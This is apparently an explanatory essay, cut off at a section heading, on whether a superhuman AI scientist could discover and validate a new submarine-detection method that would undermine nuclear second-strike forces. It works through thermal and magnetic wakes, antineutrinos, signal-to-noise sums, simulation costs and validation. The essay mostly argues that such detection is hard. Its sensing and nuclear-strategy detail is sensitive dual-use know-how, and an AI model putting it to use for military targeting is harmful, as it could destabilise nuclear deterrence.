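# Could a superhuman AI scientist discover and prove a new way to detect submarines without visible experiments?

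## The question and the steps from an idea to a trusted detector

Missile submarines (SSBNs) are nuclear-powered submarines that hide at sea and carry nuclear missiles with ranges of thousands of miles. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India have them. Their reactors need no air, so they can stay under water for months. They exist mainly to give their owners a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. An opponent who expects retaliation has little reason to attack.

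They are also the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. A *disarming first strike* is an attack meant to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A government planning one knows where the silos and bomber bases are. Missiles on trucks move around, but satellites can photograph them. A submerged submarine could be almost anywhere. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that American boats have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so the US Navy can rely on making even the initial search impractical. Russian and Chinese boats are easier to detect and leave from ports close to American allies. Those navies keep them nearer home, in defended waters called bastions, where mines, aircraft and attack submarines threaten anyone searching for them. Modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes fail to notice each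 other. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

An attacker would need to find all of the submarines at the same moment, since a single survivor could still destroy many cities. Doing so would remove the safest part of the opponent's retaliation. A government that suspected its opponent could do this might prepare its remaining missiles to launch faster, or strike first. Rand (2023), in a dissertation on quantum sensing and nuclear deterrence, notes that scholars have recently asserted that new remote sensors may soon be able to detect, track and target second-strike forces, and expects profound consequences for international security if that is true.

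A *superhuman scientist* here means an AI that reasons, designs experiments and analyses data better than any human expert, but has no special power over the physical world. It cannot calm the sea or make a ship sail faster. The worry is that such an AI might find a physical effect nobody has used before, and its owner might turn it into a trusted detector before the threatened state noticed.

### A faint pattern on the water

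Suppose a submarine moving at depth leaves a faint pattern on the surface above it. The pattern is a *signature*, any measurable trace a submarine leaves, such as sound, a magnetic disturbance or a wake. Navies mostly listen for submarines. Searching for the surface pattern instead would be *non-acoustic detection*, finding submarines by anything other than sound.

One tool for this is *synthetic aperture radar* (SAR), a radar on a moving aircraft or satellite that builds a detailed image of the sea surface, including small changes in waves. SAR images already show the wakes of surface ships, which *Ship Wake Detection in SAR Images via Sparse Regularization* (2019) sorts into turbulent water, surface waves and internal waves (waves that travel inside the water, between layers of different density). According to Stefanick, radar can detect the surface effects of submarines under certain conditions,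 but no available evidence shows that it can reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines, which travel deep and slowly.

Infrared cameras are another tool, and they have recorded a real counterpart to the pattern. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge*, filmed the water above small uncrewed vehicles. The top fraction of a millimetre of a lake or sea loses heat to the air and forms a cold skin over slightly warmer water. A moving vehicle disturbs this skin by pushing some of the warmer water up. Over three years, mostly at Tianjin Port in China, the team collected 161,485 frames with a camera sensitive to temperature differences of about 0.02 °C. A wake could extend about 42 vehicle lengths and last for minutes, but in 93.4% of cases its signal was below the noise.

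Besides camera noise, the other difficulty was *background*, which is everything else in the ocean that an instrument picks up and that can hide or imitate a signature. Wind, for example, also makes warm and cool swirls. When Zhang and colleagues compared how the brightness of single swirls changed over time, one swirl in a wake correlated more strongly with a wind-made swirl (0.67) than with another swirl in the same wake (0.42). Only the overall layout distinguished the wake, which followed the vehicle's track, from the wind-made swirls, which lined up along fronts. This finding is useful but awkward to apply at sea, because a searcher does not have the track and must recognise it from the swirls.

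The team needed the vehicles' trajectories to label the wakes. *Ground truth* is independent knowledge of where a submarine was at the time of a measurement. A navy has it for its own submarines from their logs.

*Calibration* compares an instrument's response with a known input, for example by pointing the infrared camera at a plate of known temperature and checking the reading. *Validation* is a separate step, needed because even a perfectly calibrated camera can be useless for finding submarines. It shows, by comparison with reality, that a model or detector performs as claimed under the conditions of use. For the surface pattern, validation would take a *sea trial*, a planned test in the ocean with a real submarine or a stand-in for one.

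Validation has to measure a detector's *detection probability*, the chance that it reports a submarine that is there, and its *false alarm rate*, how often it reports one that is not. Raising the detector's sensitivity raises both. Stefanick stresses that this trade-off is severe in a large search, where a sensor's software may make thousands or millions of decisions every hour about water that nearly always contains no submarine. At a million decisions an hour, a detector that raises a false alarm once in a hundred thousand decisions would still report ten nonexistent submarines every hour.

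### What "new sensing physics" can mean

*New sensing physics* means a physical effect of a submarine, unknown or so far unused, that an instrument could measure at a useful distance. The phrase covers three possibilities, which are not equally likely.

The most dramatic possibility is a new law of nature, involving some force or particle missing from present theories that a submarine would disturb or emit. This is unlikely to work, because a submarine consists of steel, water, people and a reactor at ordinary temperatures and energies, and physicists have tested matter very thoroughly under those conditions. They could have missed an extremely weak effect, but it would also be hard for a submarine detector to register.

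Antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit in huge numbers, show the problem. They were once new physics themselves; Cowan and Reines discovered neutrinos at a reactor in 1956. They pass through seawater almost unimpeded because they hardly interact with matter, which also makes them hard to detect.

A more plausible possibility is an unnoticed consequence of known laws. The equations for moving water, heat and magnetism are old, but nobody has worked out everything they imply when a large hull moves through a layered, salty, windy sea. For example, early researchers thought the thermal wake came from warm cooling water from the engine, and only recent work identified the displacement of water as a separate cause. Seawater also conducts electricity weakly, so a wake moving it through the Earth's magnetic field creates a small magnetic disturbance. As *Vessel Length Estimation from Magnetic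 Wake Signature* (2025) explains, this disturbance does not depend on the hull's material, so demagnetising the hull does not remove it.

The remaining possibility is a known effect that becomes measurable. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have long carried magnetometers to detect this, but they have had to fly low and close. Quantum magnetometers could in theory sense a hull tens of kilometres away, according to Asia Times. The field of a magnetised object falls off roughly with the cube of distance, so ten times the range takes about a thousand times the sensitivity. But CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* warns that such sensors also pick up vibration, temperature drift and electromagnetic clutter.

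Antineutrinos belong here today, and they are worth following in numbers because somebody has done the sums. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculated what a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would register as a submarine passed about three kilometres away at 18 knots. Over a six-hour window it would expect 1.6 events from the reactor and 0.11 from background. The operator then has to choose how many events should trigger an alarm:

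| Events needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting the submarine | Chance of a false alarm in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.02% |

This is for a fast boat in a narrow strait. In Hallsjö's reference model, reactor power rises with the cube of speed, so the total signal from a passage rises with the square of speed. At 5 knots, the same detector would record an average of only about 0.12 events from the submarine, roughly as many as from the background. The true figure would be somewhat higher because a real reactor also powers lights and pumps. The physics is sound, but the prospects are poor. Hallsjö finds that about 80 such detectors across the 800-kilometre gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom would still do worse than the single one at Gibraltar.

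Unnoticed consequences and newly measurable effects still matter most for the question about AI, because better thinking can help with both. An AI could search through the consequences of known equations far more widely than human researchers have. It could also improve instruments indirectly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of superconductors, which carry current without resistance and make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors. If AI helped to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, such sensors would be more practical to use in the field. By contrast, even an excellent theorist could not recognise a new law of nature without surprising observations.

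### The steps a claim must pass

An idea about the surface pattern is a long way from a detector on which a government would stake its survival. The steps between them are these:

1. A prediction. Someone calculates how strong the pattern should be for a submarine of a given size, depth and speed. Arzhannikov and Kotelnikov (2016), in *Excitation of ship waves by a submerged object*, solved a clean version exactly, for a ball moving steadily beneath a liquid without friction. Their answer has two parts, a "Bernoulli hump" and the familiar V-shaped wedge of waves. A real hull in a real sea is much messier.
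2. Evidence that the effect exists. Someone measures the pattern and rules out wind, currents and passing ships as its cause.
3. A working instrument. The camera or radar registers the pattern from a useful distance, in ordinary weather, on an aircraft or satellite that shakes and drifts.
4. Trials on one's own submarines. Ground truth is available, so these trials can give the first trustworthy figures for detection probability and false alarm rate.
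5. Checks on foreign submarines. Their hulls, habits and home waters differ, and their owners do not hand over the logs. Asia Times reports a related caution from Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute. Chinese articles describe a detection system that would cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%, and the two analysts note that it would presumably need a substantial amount of data on the targets' signatures.
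6. Known performance across an ocean. The owner knows how often the detector misses in each season, region and sea state, which matters all the more because nobody can test a first strike in advance.

An idea that passes one step may still fail the next. Physicists have a solid prediction for antineutrinos and measure them at power reactors, but they lack a practical undersea instrument. The thermal wake exists and an infrared camera records it, but the representative detection methods that Zhang and colleagues tried could not reliably pick it out. Those tests used small vehicles near a port. A missile submarine about 170 metres long moves far more water, but at greater depth, and the Tianjin data do not show which difference matters more.

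### What the verdicts on known technologies cover

Most specialists who have looked at specific technologies think the submarines will be safe for a long time. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection. He calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Navies are pursuing this improvement, and Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reported that the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise. Stefanick expects the boats to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because new sensors are easier to use for defending a country's own submarines near home than for hunting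 another country's far away. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Bruce Jones and David Victor, also holds that physics keeps the seas far from transparent, though it adds "for now".

The main dissent comes from Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), they judged that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They looked at broad areas of future science instead of currently fashionable technologies, and combined their judgements with software that intelligence analysts use when data are poor or speculative. They estimated that progress in hiding submarines would only lower the probability of detection from very likely to likely. This approach leaves room for discoveries nobody has made yet, but the answer rests on estimates about whole fields, which nobody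 can check the way one can check Hallsjö's event counts.

Writers on AI strategy have also raised the possibility, usually in passing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a "transparent ocean" among possible superweapons and says it would reveal the location of nuclear submarines. The list ends with "unknown unknowns", weapons that cannot yet be foreseen. The paper says little else about submarines and proposes no mechanism or path to a working detector, so it is a reason to ask the question but not evidence for an answer.

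Pruet and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The following decade would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate. They estimate that the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of the life of the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, the next American type, before that boat had even made its first deployment. They intend this as an illustration and don't predict timing. They also leave open whether AI could make significant discoveries inside a datacentre, where outsiders would see very little.

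The thought experiment makes the strong assumption that the whole path speeds up tenfold, including sea trials. A hypothetical programme might need four years of thinking and six years of building, sailing and waiting for the right season. Making the thinking ten times faster would shorten the programme from ten years to 6.4. For a tenfold gain overall, AI would also have to replace most of the work at sea or make it unnecessary.

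Even so, Sanchez's verdict does not rule out a new detection method. He examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and finding that each falls short is not direct evidence about an effect outside that list. The thermal wake shows how such a review can go wrong. The camera at Tianjin recorded one from a vehicle that discharged no cooling water, which someone who knew only the cooling-water explanation would reasonably have thought impossible. Sanchez's verdict about "the coming decades" also depends on how fast science moves, which a superhuman scientist might change.

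But some of the arguments that favor submarines over searchers also apply to effects nobody has found. Stefanick's point about false alarms holds for any sensor that must search a lot of empty water. So does his point that a submarine can move into an area the searcher has already covered, and an opponent can add decoys and jamming. Specific detection ranges don't carry over, because they depend on the effect. An unknown effect would have to be detectable from far away and look unlike anything the sea produces by itself, and a theorist can begin to examine both properties without running experiments.

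## What theory and simulation can settle before any test

A prediction about a new signature has to cover the sea and the instrument as well as the submarine. The theorist first calculates how the hull changes the water, temperature or magnetic field around it, then how much of that disturbance survives propagation to the sensor. The theorist also estimates the background at the sensor in the same units. Dividing the surviving signal by the typical size of the background gives the *signal-to-noise ratio*. Noise alone rarely produces a reading as large as a signal with a ratio of 5, but at 0.01 a single measurement is nearly useless.

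### Following a signal from the hull to the sensor

How would a missile submarine 170 metres long and 13 metres wide affect the surface above it when moving at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots) at a depth of 100 metres?

An obvious candidate is the V-shaped wake that follows any ship. Waves can only follow a vessel if they keep pace with it, and in deep water longer waves travel faster, so the vessel's speed fixes their length. Rabaud and Moisy (2013), in *Ship wakes*, give the length of the wave that travels in the ship's own direction as 2πU²/g, where U is the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. For this submarine it is 16 metres, and the other waves in the wake are shorter. The motion beneath a wave shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every sixth of a wavelength of depth, and the surface waves a hull raises weaken at the same rate as the hull goes deeper. At 100 metres, the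 reduction is a factor of about 10¹⁷, so a hull that could raise one-metre waves near the surface would raise waves far smaller than a proton. At 15 metres per second and the same depth, the longest waves would measure 144 metres and the reduction would be only a factor of about 80.

So theory alone can rule out this way of finding a slow, deep boat. The result follows from gravity and the fact that water hardly compresses, and no plausible error in the inputs would make up a factor of 10¹⁷.

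The hull also pushes water aside, which shifts the surface directly above it. This shift, called the "Bernoulli hump" in Arzhannikov and Kotelnikov's solution for a moving ball, fades much more slowly with depth. A standard simplification replaces the hull with a point at the bow that emits water and a point at the stern that absorbs it. For this submarine, that model gives a surface displacement of about 4 millimetres, spread over a couple of hundred metres.

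In a moderate sea with waves 2 metres high, the surface is typically half a metre above or below its mean level. A single height measurement therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.008. Averaging improves the ratio with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so reaching a ratio of 5 takes about 390,000 of them. If the waves pass every 8 seconds, one spot on the surface provides an independent measurement about that often, so collecting enough would take 36 days, during which the submarine would travel more than 15,000 kilometres.

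A good analyst would do much better by averaging over an area that moves along a guessed track and filtering out everything that moves the way wind waves have to move. A superhuman scientist might gain a lot here. But the filter would leave slower disturbances, such as internal waves and currents, and no law fixes how strong they are in a given place on a given day.

The same division between laws and measurements runs through the whole calculation:

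| Link | What exact laws provide | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Conservation of mass, momentum and energy | Hull shape, speed and depth; constants in approximate models of turbulence |
| Propagation | Equations for waves, heat and magnetic fields | Layers of temperature and salt, currents, conductivity |
| Background | Rules for how each kind of disturbance can move | How strong the disturbances are and how often extreme ones occur |
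| Sensor | The lowest possible noise at a given temperature | Vibration, drift and faults on the actual aircraft or satellite |

Other signatures need the same treatment. *Vessel Length Estimation from Magnetic Wake Signature* derives the magnetic wake from the shape of the hull. It uses the Kochin function, which adds up the contributions of all the submerged parts of the hull, to find the strength of the ship's waves in each direction. From the waves it calculates the velocity of the water, and then the magnetic disturbance that the moving water creates. Because this derivation depends on the ship's waves, the magnetic signal it predicts would be as hopeless for detecting a slow, deep submarine as the waves themselves. A theorist would have to calculate separately how the turbulent water behind the hull affects the magnetic field.

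In layered water, a disturbance can also reach the surface through internal waves. *A Fourier/Modal-Spectral-Element Method for the Simulation of High-Reynolds Number Incompressible Stratified Flows* (2025) includes simulations of a sphere's wake in such water. The simulated internal waves spread at close to 45° from the vertical, the angle seen in laboratory experiments. Applying such a result at sea requires measuring the layers there. Theorists can also overlook what the equations imply, as when Seasat, a radar satellite launched in 1978, returned images of patterns that nobody had predicted.

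### How much a better mind could infer from little data

Perhaps a much better mind would need far fewer measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people badly underestimate how far reasoning can go. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans with an average IQ of 140 see stars start to flicker in a code. They receive a grid of about four million bits, then another grid every ten years. From these they work out the physics of the senders' universe, and by the fifth grid the data look almost exactly as they expect. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used observations very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

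He accepts a limit. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. He argues only that human science comes nowhere near this limit.

A computational physicist replied in 2023 under the pen name titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. More videos might not help, because two apples side by side also change the airflow, which might push them together slightly. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal also revealed that the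 post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims, which could both be true. Yudkowsky wrote that relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, while titotal denies that anyone could establish it from the pictures. A LessWrong commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* argued that quantum theory more or less requires weak gravity to look like relativity, so a theorist might reach relativity without astronomical data. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down, so someone who had seen only the apple should prefer it.

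An AI looking for submarines would start with far more than one looking at an apple, because it would have the known laws, a library of oceanography and the results of every published experiment. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to Yudkowsky, argues that intelligence can only skip steps by reusing knowledge that came from somewhere else. That counts against deducing physics from an apple, but it favours an AI that has inherited Cavendish's result and everything since. Such an AI could probably produce a very good list of candidate effects. Yudkowsky's own limit matters when the AI has to choose between them. If no instrument has recorded the surface finely enough for a submarine to make a difference to the data, thinking harder about the data will not reveal the submarine.

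Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, offers a useful way to sort such cases in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, he considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence achieves when other things are in short supply. The limiting factors he lists are the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans and the laws of physics. He still expects powerful AI to speed up discovery in biology at least tenfold.

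Ten times as many drones could collect ten times as much data at sea this winter, but researchers would still have to wait a year for data about the next one. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks that even the outside world may not hold AI back for long, because humanlike robots could speed up experiments by a factor of ten or more. That might well be true of experiments in a chemistry laboratory.

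### What AI can already calculate

AI systems can already do much of the calculating. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Without web search it solved 46. The team at first marked several of its correct answers wrong, but then found the errors were in the human solutions.

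One of the problems is distantly related to submarine detection. A fluid flows over a flat plate, and the agent has to find the spacing of the first disturbances that develop at a certain height above the plate. The agent sets up a grid, solves the equations of flow, extracts the velocities and measures the spacing. The question states or implies everything the agent needs, including the speed of the fluid and the width of the region, so anyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same answer. For a hull in the Norwegian Sea in February, the agent would also need to know the state of the water flowing towards the hull.

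Chandra and colleagues describe the problems in their collection as "turn-the-crank", meaning that known techniques extend a known result. A physicist has usually built a theory and chosen a good question before reaching such a calculation. In the team's experience, current agents choose problems poorly and seldom switch to a more tractable one when stuck. A superhuman scientist would by definition lack these weaknesses, but would still need the missing facts about the water.

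The one problem that GPT-6-Astra failed, and that no other agent solved, was an *inverse problem*. The agents were given a curve and had to find an equation that would produce it, much as a searcher who sees a pattern has to work out what made it. The failure proves little about inverse problems in general because the question relied on some wordplay. Computers can solve enormous inverse problems if the equations are known. According to the University of Texas at Austin, a tsunami warning system for the Cascadia fault zone off North America solves one with a billion unknown parameters in 0.2 seconds. That system relies on known wave physics, whereas someone searching for new sensing physics may not know which equations to invert.

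Checking an answer can also be hard, because a matching number does not establish that the argument behind it is valid. The benchmark *PHYRD* (2026), which is based on this principle, tests whether AI systems can rederive 63 published results in theoretical physics and work out 43 variations under changed conditions. The systems' remaining failures involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra. This matters for a submarine signature because two mechanisms might predict the same 4 millimetres at one depth and disagree by a factor of a hundred at another.

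AI can go very far without experiments when the equations contain everything it needs. In September 2026, about 10,000 cooperating AI agents took about 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing liquids and gases, can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof is about the equations and doesn't show how water moves behind a particular hull.

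### Resolving every eddy

The difficulty of calculating that flow depends partly on its *Reynolds number*, which measures how strongly the flow's momentum outweighs the friction inside the fluid. It equals speed times length divided by the fluid's viscosity. For the example submarine, this is 5 × 170 / 10⁻⁶ = 8.5 × 10⁸, or 850 million.

At a high Reynolds number, large eddies break up into much smaller ones before friction stops them. The hull is longer than the smallest eddies by a factor of about the Reynolds number to the power of 3/4, which makes those eddies about 0.03 millimetres across here. A simulation that resolves all of them needs grid points at roughly that spacing in three dimensions, so the number of points grows as the Reynolds number to the power of 9/4 and reaches about 10²⁰ for this hull.

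The largest flow simulations fall well short of 10²⁰ grid points. Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*, simulated rocket exhaust with more than 100 trillion (10¹⁴) points. According to *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan*, a news item from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the team later passed a quadrillion unknowns on another machine, which is about 200 trillion points at five unknowns per point. *February 2026* (2026), from OLCF, the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists a turbulence simulation with 35 trillion points. A grid of 10²⁰ points would be half a million times larger than the record. If computer capacity doubled every two years, reaching that size would take about 38 years.

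But 10²⁰ is a pessimistic figure, because it puts the finest grid everywhere. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, worked out the cost of simulating the turbulent layer next to a flat plate when the grid becomes coarser away from the surface. They also covered *large-eddy simulation*, a cheaper method that calculates the large eddies and uses an approximate model for the small ones. It can either resolve the region next to the wall or replace that region with a model too. At a Reynolds number of a billion, their formulas give roughly these costs:

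| Method | Grid points | Time steps while the hull moves one length |
|---|---|---|
| Every eddy, finest grid only where needed | 10¹⁴ | 16 million |
| Large-eddy simulation, wall region resolved | 2 × 10¹² | 2 million |
| Large-eddy simulation, wall region modelled | 3 × 10⁹ | 65,000 |

The plate in these figures is a quarter as wide as it is long. A 170-metre plate would be about 42 metres wide, close to the circumference of a hull 13 metres in diameter, so it resembles a hull cut open and laid flat. The figures exclude the wake behind the hull and the layered water above it, which matter more for detection.

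With this correction, simulating every eddy near the hull becomes possible but would take an enormous amount of computing. El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer when *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) appeared, has a peak speed of 2.79 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If each grid point took a thousand operations per time step, El Capitan would need about a week at peak speed to simulate the 34 seconds in which the submarine travels its own length. With 10²⁰ points and the same number of time steps, it would need about 18,000 years. Actual programs run far below peak speed, so both calculations would take longer.

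Practical work uses the methods that need less computation, on smaller models. *Assessment of Hybrid RANS-LES and WALE Formulations for Wake and Resistance Prediction* (2025) simulated a scaled-down version of the BB2, a generic submarine design, which took four to five months on 500 processor cores. Other studies use the Suboff, a hull shape from the US defence research agency DARPA. *Large-eddy simulation of hydrodynamic noise from turbulent flows past an axisymmetric hull* (2024) covers the bare hull at a Reynolds number of 12 million, and *Effects of appendages on the turbulence and flow noise of a submarine* (2025) adds a sail and fins at the same Reynolds number. The full-size boat's Reynolds number is about seventy times higher.

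Machine learning could greatly reduce the computing time such simulations need. A *learned surrogate* is a program trained on the results of detailed simulations or experiments to estimate new results quickly. It can also replace a single computationally demanding part of a simulation. *A features-embedded-learning immersed boundary model for large-eddy simulation of turbulent flows* (2025) applies a learned model to the Suboff at a Reynolds number of 1.2 million, on grids of about 5 million and 96 million points. *Realizability-Constrained Machine Learning for Turbulence Closures in Wake Flows* (2026) describes a test on the same hull at 1.1 million. The Reynolds number for the sphere in layered water reached only 400,000. Using these methods for a missile submarine means extrapolating by a factor of several hundred to a couple of thousand, and nobody has a fully resolved simulation at a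 Reynolds number of a billion to train on or compare with.

A superhuman scientist could probably close much of this gap. Finding a better approximation to known equations is a well-defined problem that the AI can work on inside a datacentre, and the modelled version with 3 billion points already fits on today's machines. It seems reasonable to assume the AI has a perfect flow solver and ask what it would still lack.

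### Why averages are not enough

A perfect solver can only calculate what follows from its starting conditions. To predict the background at a particular place and time, it would need the temperature, salt content and motion of all the surrounding water, as well as the wind. Small errors in these inputs grow quickly. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that chaos theory sets firm limits on some predictions, however intelligent the predictor is. The searcher therefore has to use statistics about the sea.

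Averages are mostly enough for modelling the source, since a detector doesn't have to predict each wave. A sensor hundreds of metres from the hull responds mainly to the average shape of the wake, and the 0.03-millimetre eddies make almost no difference. This is also why simulation methods that need less computation are so useful.

The reply fails for the background because false alarms come from unusual moments. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever a reading exceeds five times the typical noise, and the noise follows a bell curve. At a million decisions an hour, it would raise a false alarm about once every three and a half hours. If the noise doubles for 1% of the time, perhaps as a group of internal waves passes, the typical noise over the whole period rises by only about 1.5%, but false alarms rise to about 62 an hour, more than 200 times as many.

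To choose a threshold that avoids these alarms without missing too many submarines, the operator would have to know how often the sea behaves unusually and by how much. They would also have to know whether unusual readings come in clusters, because errors with a shared cause don't cancel out when neighbouring measurements are averaged. Likewise, if the air pushes titotal's apples together every time, a million videos will all contain the same error.

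The AI could simulate some of the ocean background and collect rare events from the simulation. A model of internal waves, for example, could generate thousands of years of data, including storms that no instrument ever recorded. But the world's oceans contain about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres of water, so even one grid point per cubic metre would require several thousand times as many points as the largest simulation to date. A smaller region is more manageable, but its model needs measured wind, tides and currents at the edges. The Navier–Stokes equations also don't predict the natural oily films that smooth out small waves on the sea surface, or the fish, plankton and passing ships in the water.

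The smaller the signal, the more accurately we need to know the sea's natural background. Rough statistics would be enough for an effect a thousand times larger than anything the sea produces, but for a displacement of 4 millimetres, whether the detector works at all depends on the details of the background.

### Solving the equations correctly and solving the correct equations

Engineers check a simulation in two ways. *Verification* shows that the program solves its equations correctly, and an AI can do it almost entirely by computer. It can refine the grid until the answer stops changing, compare the program with exact solutions, or prove parts of the code correct. *Validation* shows how well the simulation matches reality, so it requires measurements. The BB2 team used laboratory data from the French company Naval Group, which can support its model for a small hull in a tank. Supporting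 the model for a full-size boat requires measurements at sea, so the US Navy validates its models there.

Correct mathematics can still give a wrong prediction, as happened with the angle of a ship's wake. In 1887 Lord Kelvin calculated that the V-shaped pattern spreads 19.47° to each side of the ship's path, regardless of speed. His mathematics was correct, and the result entered the textbooks. More than a century later, Rabaud and Moisy measured wakes in images of actual ships. Many slower ships matched Kelvin's angle, but fast boats left narrower wakes, including a speedboat whose wake had an angle of about 9°.

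Existing physics explains the narrow wakes. Kelvin had calculated the outer edge of the wave pattern, but the most visible waves are the tallest ones, which can lie well inside that edge. *What is the apparent angle of a Kelvin ship wave pattern?* (2014) calculated the pattern for submerged objects and found that the visible angle depends on the object's speed and size. An AI that was asked where the tallest waves are could have predicted the narrow wakes before anyone looked at the images. But checking Kelvin's calculation would never have prompted that question, because the calculation was correct.

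### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

American nuclear weapons are the best case for trusting simulation in place of tests. The United States relies on them for its security but has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September 1992. Its weapons laboratories maintain the arsenal through *stockpile stewardship*, a programme of simulations, inspections and experiments without nuclear explosions. Livermore, one of the laboratories, moved its El Capitan supercomputer from open research to classified work in 2025. Every year, the heads of the laboratories assess whether the weapons still work and whether the country needs to resume testing.

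The laboratories can check those simulations against records from the 1,054 nuclear tests the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992. The weapons in the arsenal are also based on designs that worked in tests, and engineers avoid changing those designs much. Even so, the laboratories still use powerful lasers to reproduce some of the conditions in a nuclear explosion, and they compress plutonium with chemical explosives in quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction.

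The test record also shows how wrong a prediction can be without such evidence. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to release energy equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it broke up under fast neutrons and fed the reaction. The error was in the calculation's inputs, so a faster computer would have produced the same wrong answer.

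The Hiroshima bomb is a better precedent for trusting an untested weapon. The physicists at Los Alamos tested their plutonium device in the desert in July 1945, but they considered the uranium bomb so simple that they delivered it without a full test, and it worked. But they had already measured the important properties of uranium in the laboratory and fired the gun mechanism many times with other materials, and the design had a comfortable margin for error. An untested submarine detector could in principle justify the same confidence if the signal were very strong and someone had measured every important input separately.

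The stewardship programme still avoids nuclear explosions under the policy the US government described in late 2025. That October, President Trump called for nuclear testing on an equal basis with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

A detector based on new sensing physics would start with no equivalent of the 1,054 explosions. It would also have to work in constantly changing surroundings, whereas a warhead sits in storage under conditions its owner controls. The nearest substitute would be a large archive of ocean measurements taken while submarines passed at known positions. Navies, oceanographers and space agencies have recorded the oceans for decades for their own reasons, and an AI could search those recordings without sending out a ship.

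## What existing recordings could reveal

On 25 January 1995, the British merchant ship *Lima* sailed into brightly glowing water off Somalia. Sailors had described such "milky seas" for centuries, and luminous bacteria probably cause them. In 2005, Miller, Haddock and colleagues reported checking old images from American military weather satellites for the ship's position. An image from about half an hour after the crew's report showed a patch of light covering 15,400 square kilometres. The satellites mainly monitored clouds, and nobody had previously reported seeing glowing sea life with their sensor.

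A navy could search old recordings for its own submarines in the same way, since it knows where they were. This is the strongest shortcut available to a superhuman AI scientist, which could find an unknown signature without new measurements if the recordings happen to contain one.

Finding the glow was hard even with an exact position, and Miller told Eos that the *Lima*'s clear records made it possible. According to Astronomy's *Earth's 'Milky seas' observed from space and sea*, milky seas are up to 1,000 times fainter than moonlight and look much like clouds or the faint glow of the upper atmosphere, and the 1995 images were too poor for researchers to learn much from them. Newer sensors did better, picking up a possible milky sea of more than 100,000 square kilometres south of Java in 2019. *Boat encounter with the 2019 Java bioluminescent milky sea* (Miller, 2022) describes how a yacht's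 crew later confirmed that they had sailed through it. A submarine hunter would also eventually have to start from the image and confirm the detection afterward.

### The main archives

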